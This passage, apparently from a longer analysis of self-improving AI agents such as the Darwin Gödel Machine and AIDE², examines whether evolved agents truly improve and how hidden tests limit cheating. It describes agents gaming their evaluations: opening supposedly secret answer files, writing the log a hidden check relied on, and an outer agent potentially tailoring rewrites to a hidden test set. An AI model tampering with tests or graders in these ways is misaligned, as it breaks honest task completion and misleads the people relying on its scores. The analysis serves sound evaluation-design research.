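Every final agent solved some tasks that the original never had, and failed every time on others that the original had solved. In one lineage, reliability rose by 5.2 points while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of this turnover would occur even if the agent didn't change. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same agent were tested twice, it would therefore appear to lose that task about a quarter of the time. Even so, a rising average can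 hide real losses, including the loss of a rule that few tasks check.

On new benchmarks, coverage fell by at most one point for seven of the eight agents evolved on banking tasks and rose by 1.8 to 8.0 points for seven of the eight evolved on coding tasks. All four coding agents with editable source code became less reliable on the new coding benchmark, even though three of them solved a wider range of tasks.

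The setup closest to a skill library was in Codex, where two of the methods turned feedback into reusable lessons. In all four of those lineages, reliability on their original benchmark fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The drops are small, but they don't support the idea that repeatedly editing prompts and skills necessarily helps.

AIDE²'s gains transferred better. On four benchmarks not used in selection, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent beat the original and matched or beat the human-built agent. The gains also carried over to two stronger models on ALE-Bench, but on a set of machine-learning tasks, the strongest model gained almost nothing. Srikanth and colleagues selected for performance on three different kinds of task, which may be why the changes were more general. They also tested only one lineage for transfer, whereas Wang and colleagues tested 16.

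High scores also poorly predicted which agents would improve most. Wang and colleagues produced three new versions of each final agent by the same process, and the top scorer did not improve most on average in any of the four groups. This supports keeping an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but an archive also keeps exploits. A stricter rule for admitting new versions, which required a higher average and few losses, retained the best candidate in only 6 of 16 pools, compared with 15 under the original rules.

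### What hidden tests can and can't prevent

Comparing the Darwin Gödel Machine with AIDE² does not show that the first produced a cheat because its agents could tamper with the test, or that the second reduced cheating because its selection score was hidden. The systems also differ in other ways, including their models, tasks and definitions of cheating. A direct test would start several runs of AIDE² from the same agent, select on visible scores in half of them and hidden scores in the rest, and compare reward hacking in the final agents.

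The individual failures show what a hidden test needs. The agent could open the files containing the saved contract answers, which were supposed to be secret, and it wrote the log that the hidden marker check depended on. In a skill library, the agent should be unable to write to the test cases, the scoring code or the records that the scoring code reads. The billing agent's hand-checked orders would offer little protection if the agent's own software reported how many were correct.

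A fixed grader prevents tampering, but its mistakes also stay in place. If the wrong label on the tax clauses had been in a hidden set that nobody could edit, the system would still have favoured deleting the tax rules. Hidden tests that resemble the visible ones also miss the same errors. For example, a hidden set of only valid programs would not have revealed that Claude's compiler accepted invalid ones. People therefore need a way to correct the grader that the agent cannot use.

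Repeated selection on a hidden test set gradually makes its scores less reliable, even if the set never leaks. Suppose all 99 of AIDE²'s rewrites had been as good as the original, and each grade had contained random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest-scoring one would still have scored about 0.025 above its true value, a third of the reported rise. The real error may have been larger or smaller. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a worse agent can be adopted because of one lucky grade, and that every later rewrite then builds on that agent.

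The agent proposing the rewrites can also learn about the hidden set from the results. In AIDE², the research agent never sees its hidden scores, but the outer agent reads all the earlier grades and can examine the evaluation records. After enough rounds, the outer agent could adapt its rewrites to the specific tasks in the set. The line warning about hidden data shows that at least general facts about the grading can reach the research agent through these rewrites.

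The usual protection is a second hidden test set that is not used for selection. The four outside benchmarks served this purpose for AIDE², and the results on them are much better evidence of improvement than the rise in its grade. Later selection may have achieved less. The agent accepted at step 85 had a higher grade than the one accepted at step 47, but it scored slightly lower on two of the four benchmarks, by margins that could be chance. A company that tests its skill library every week would need to use the second set rarely and replace its cases occasionally.
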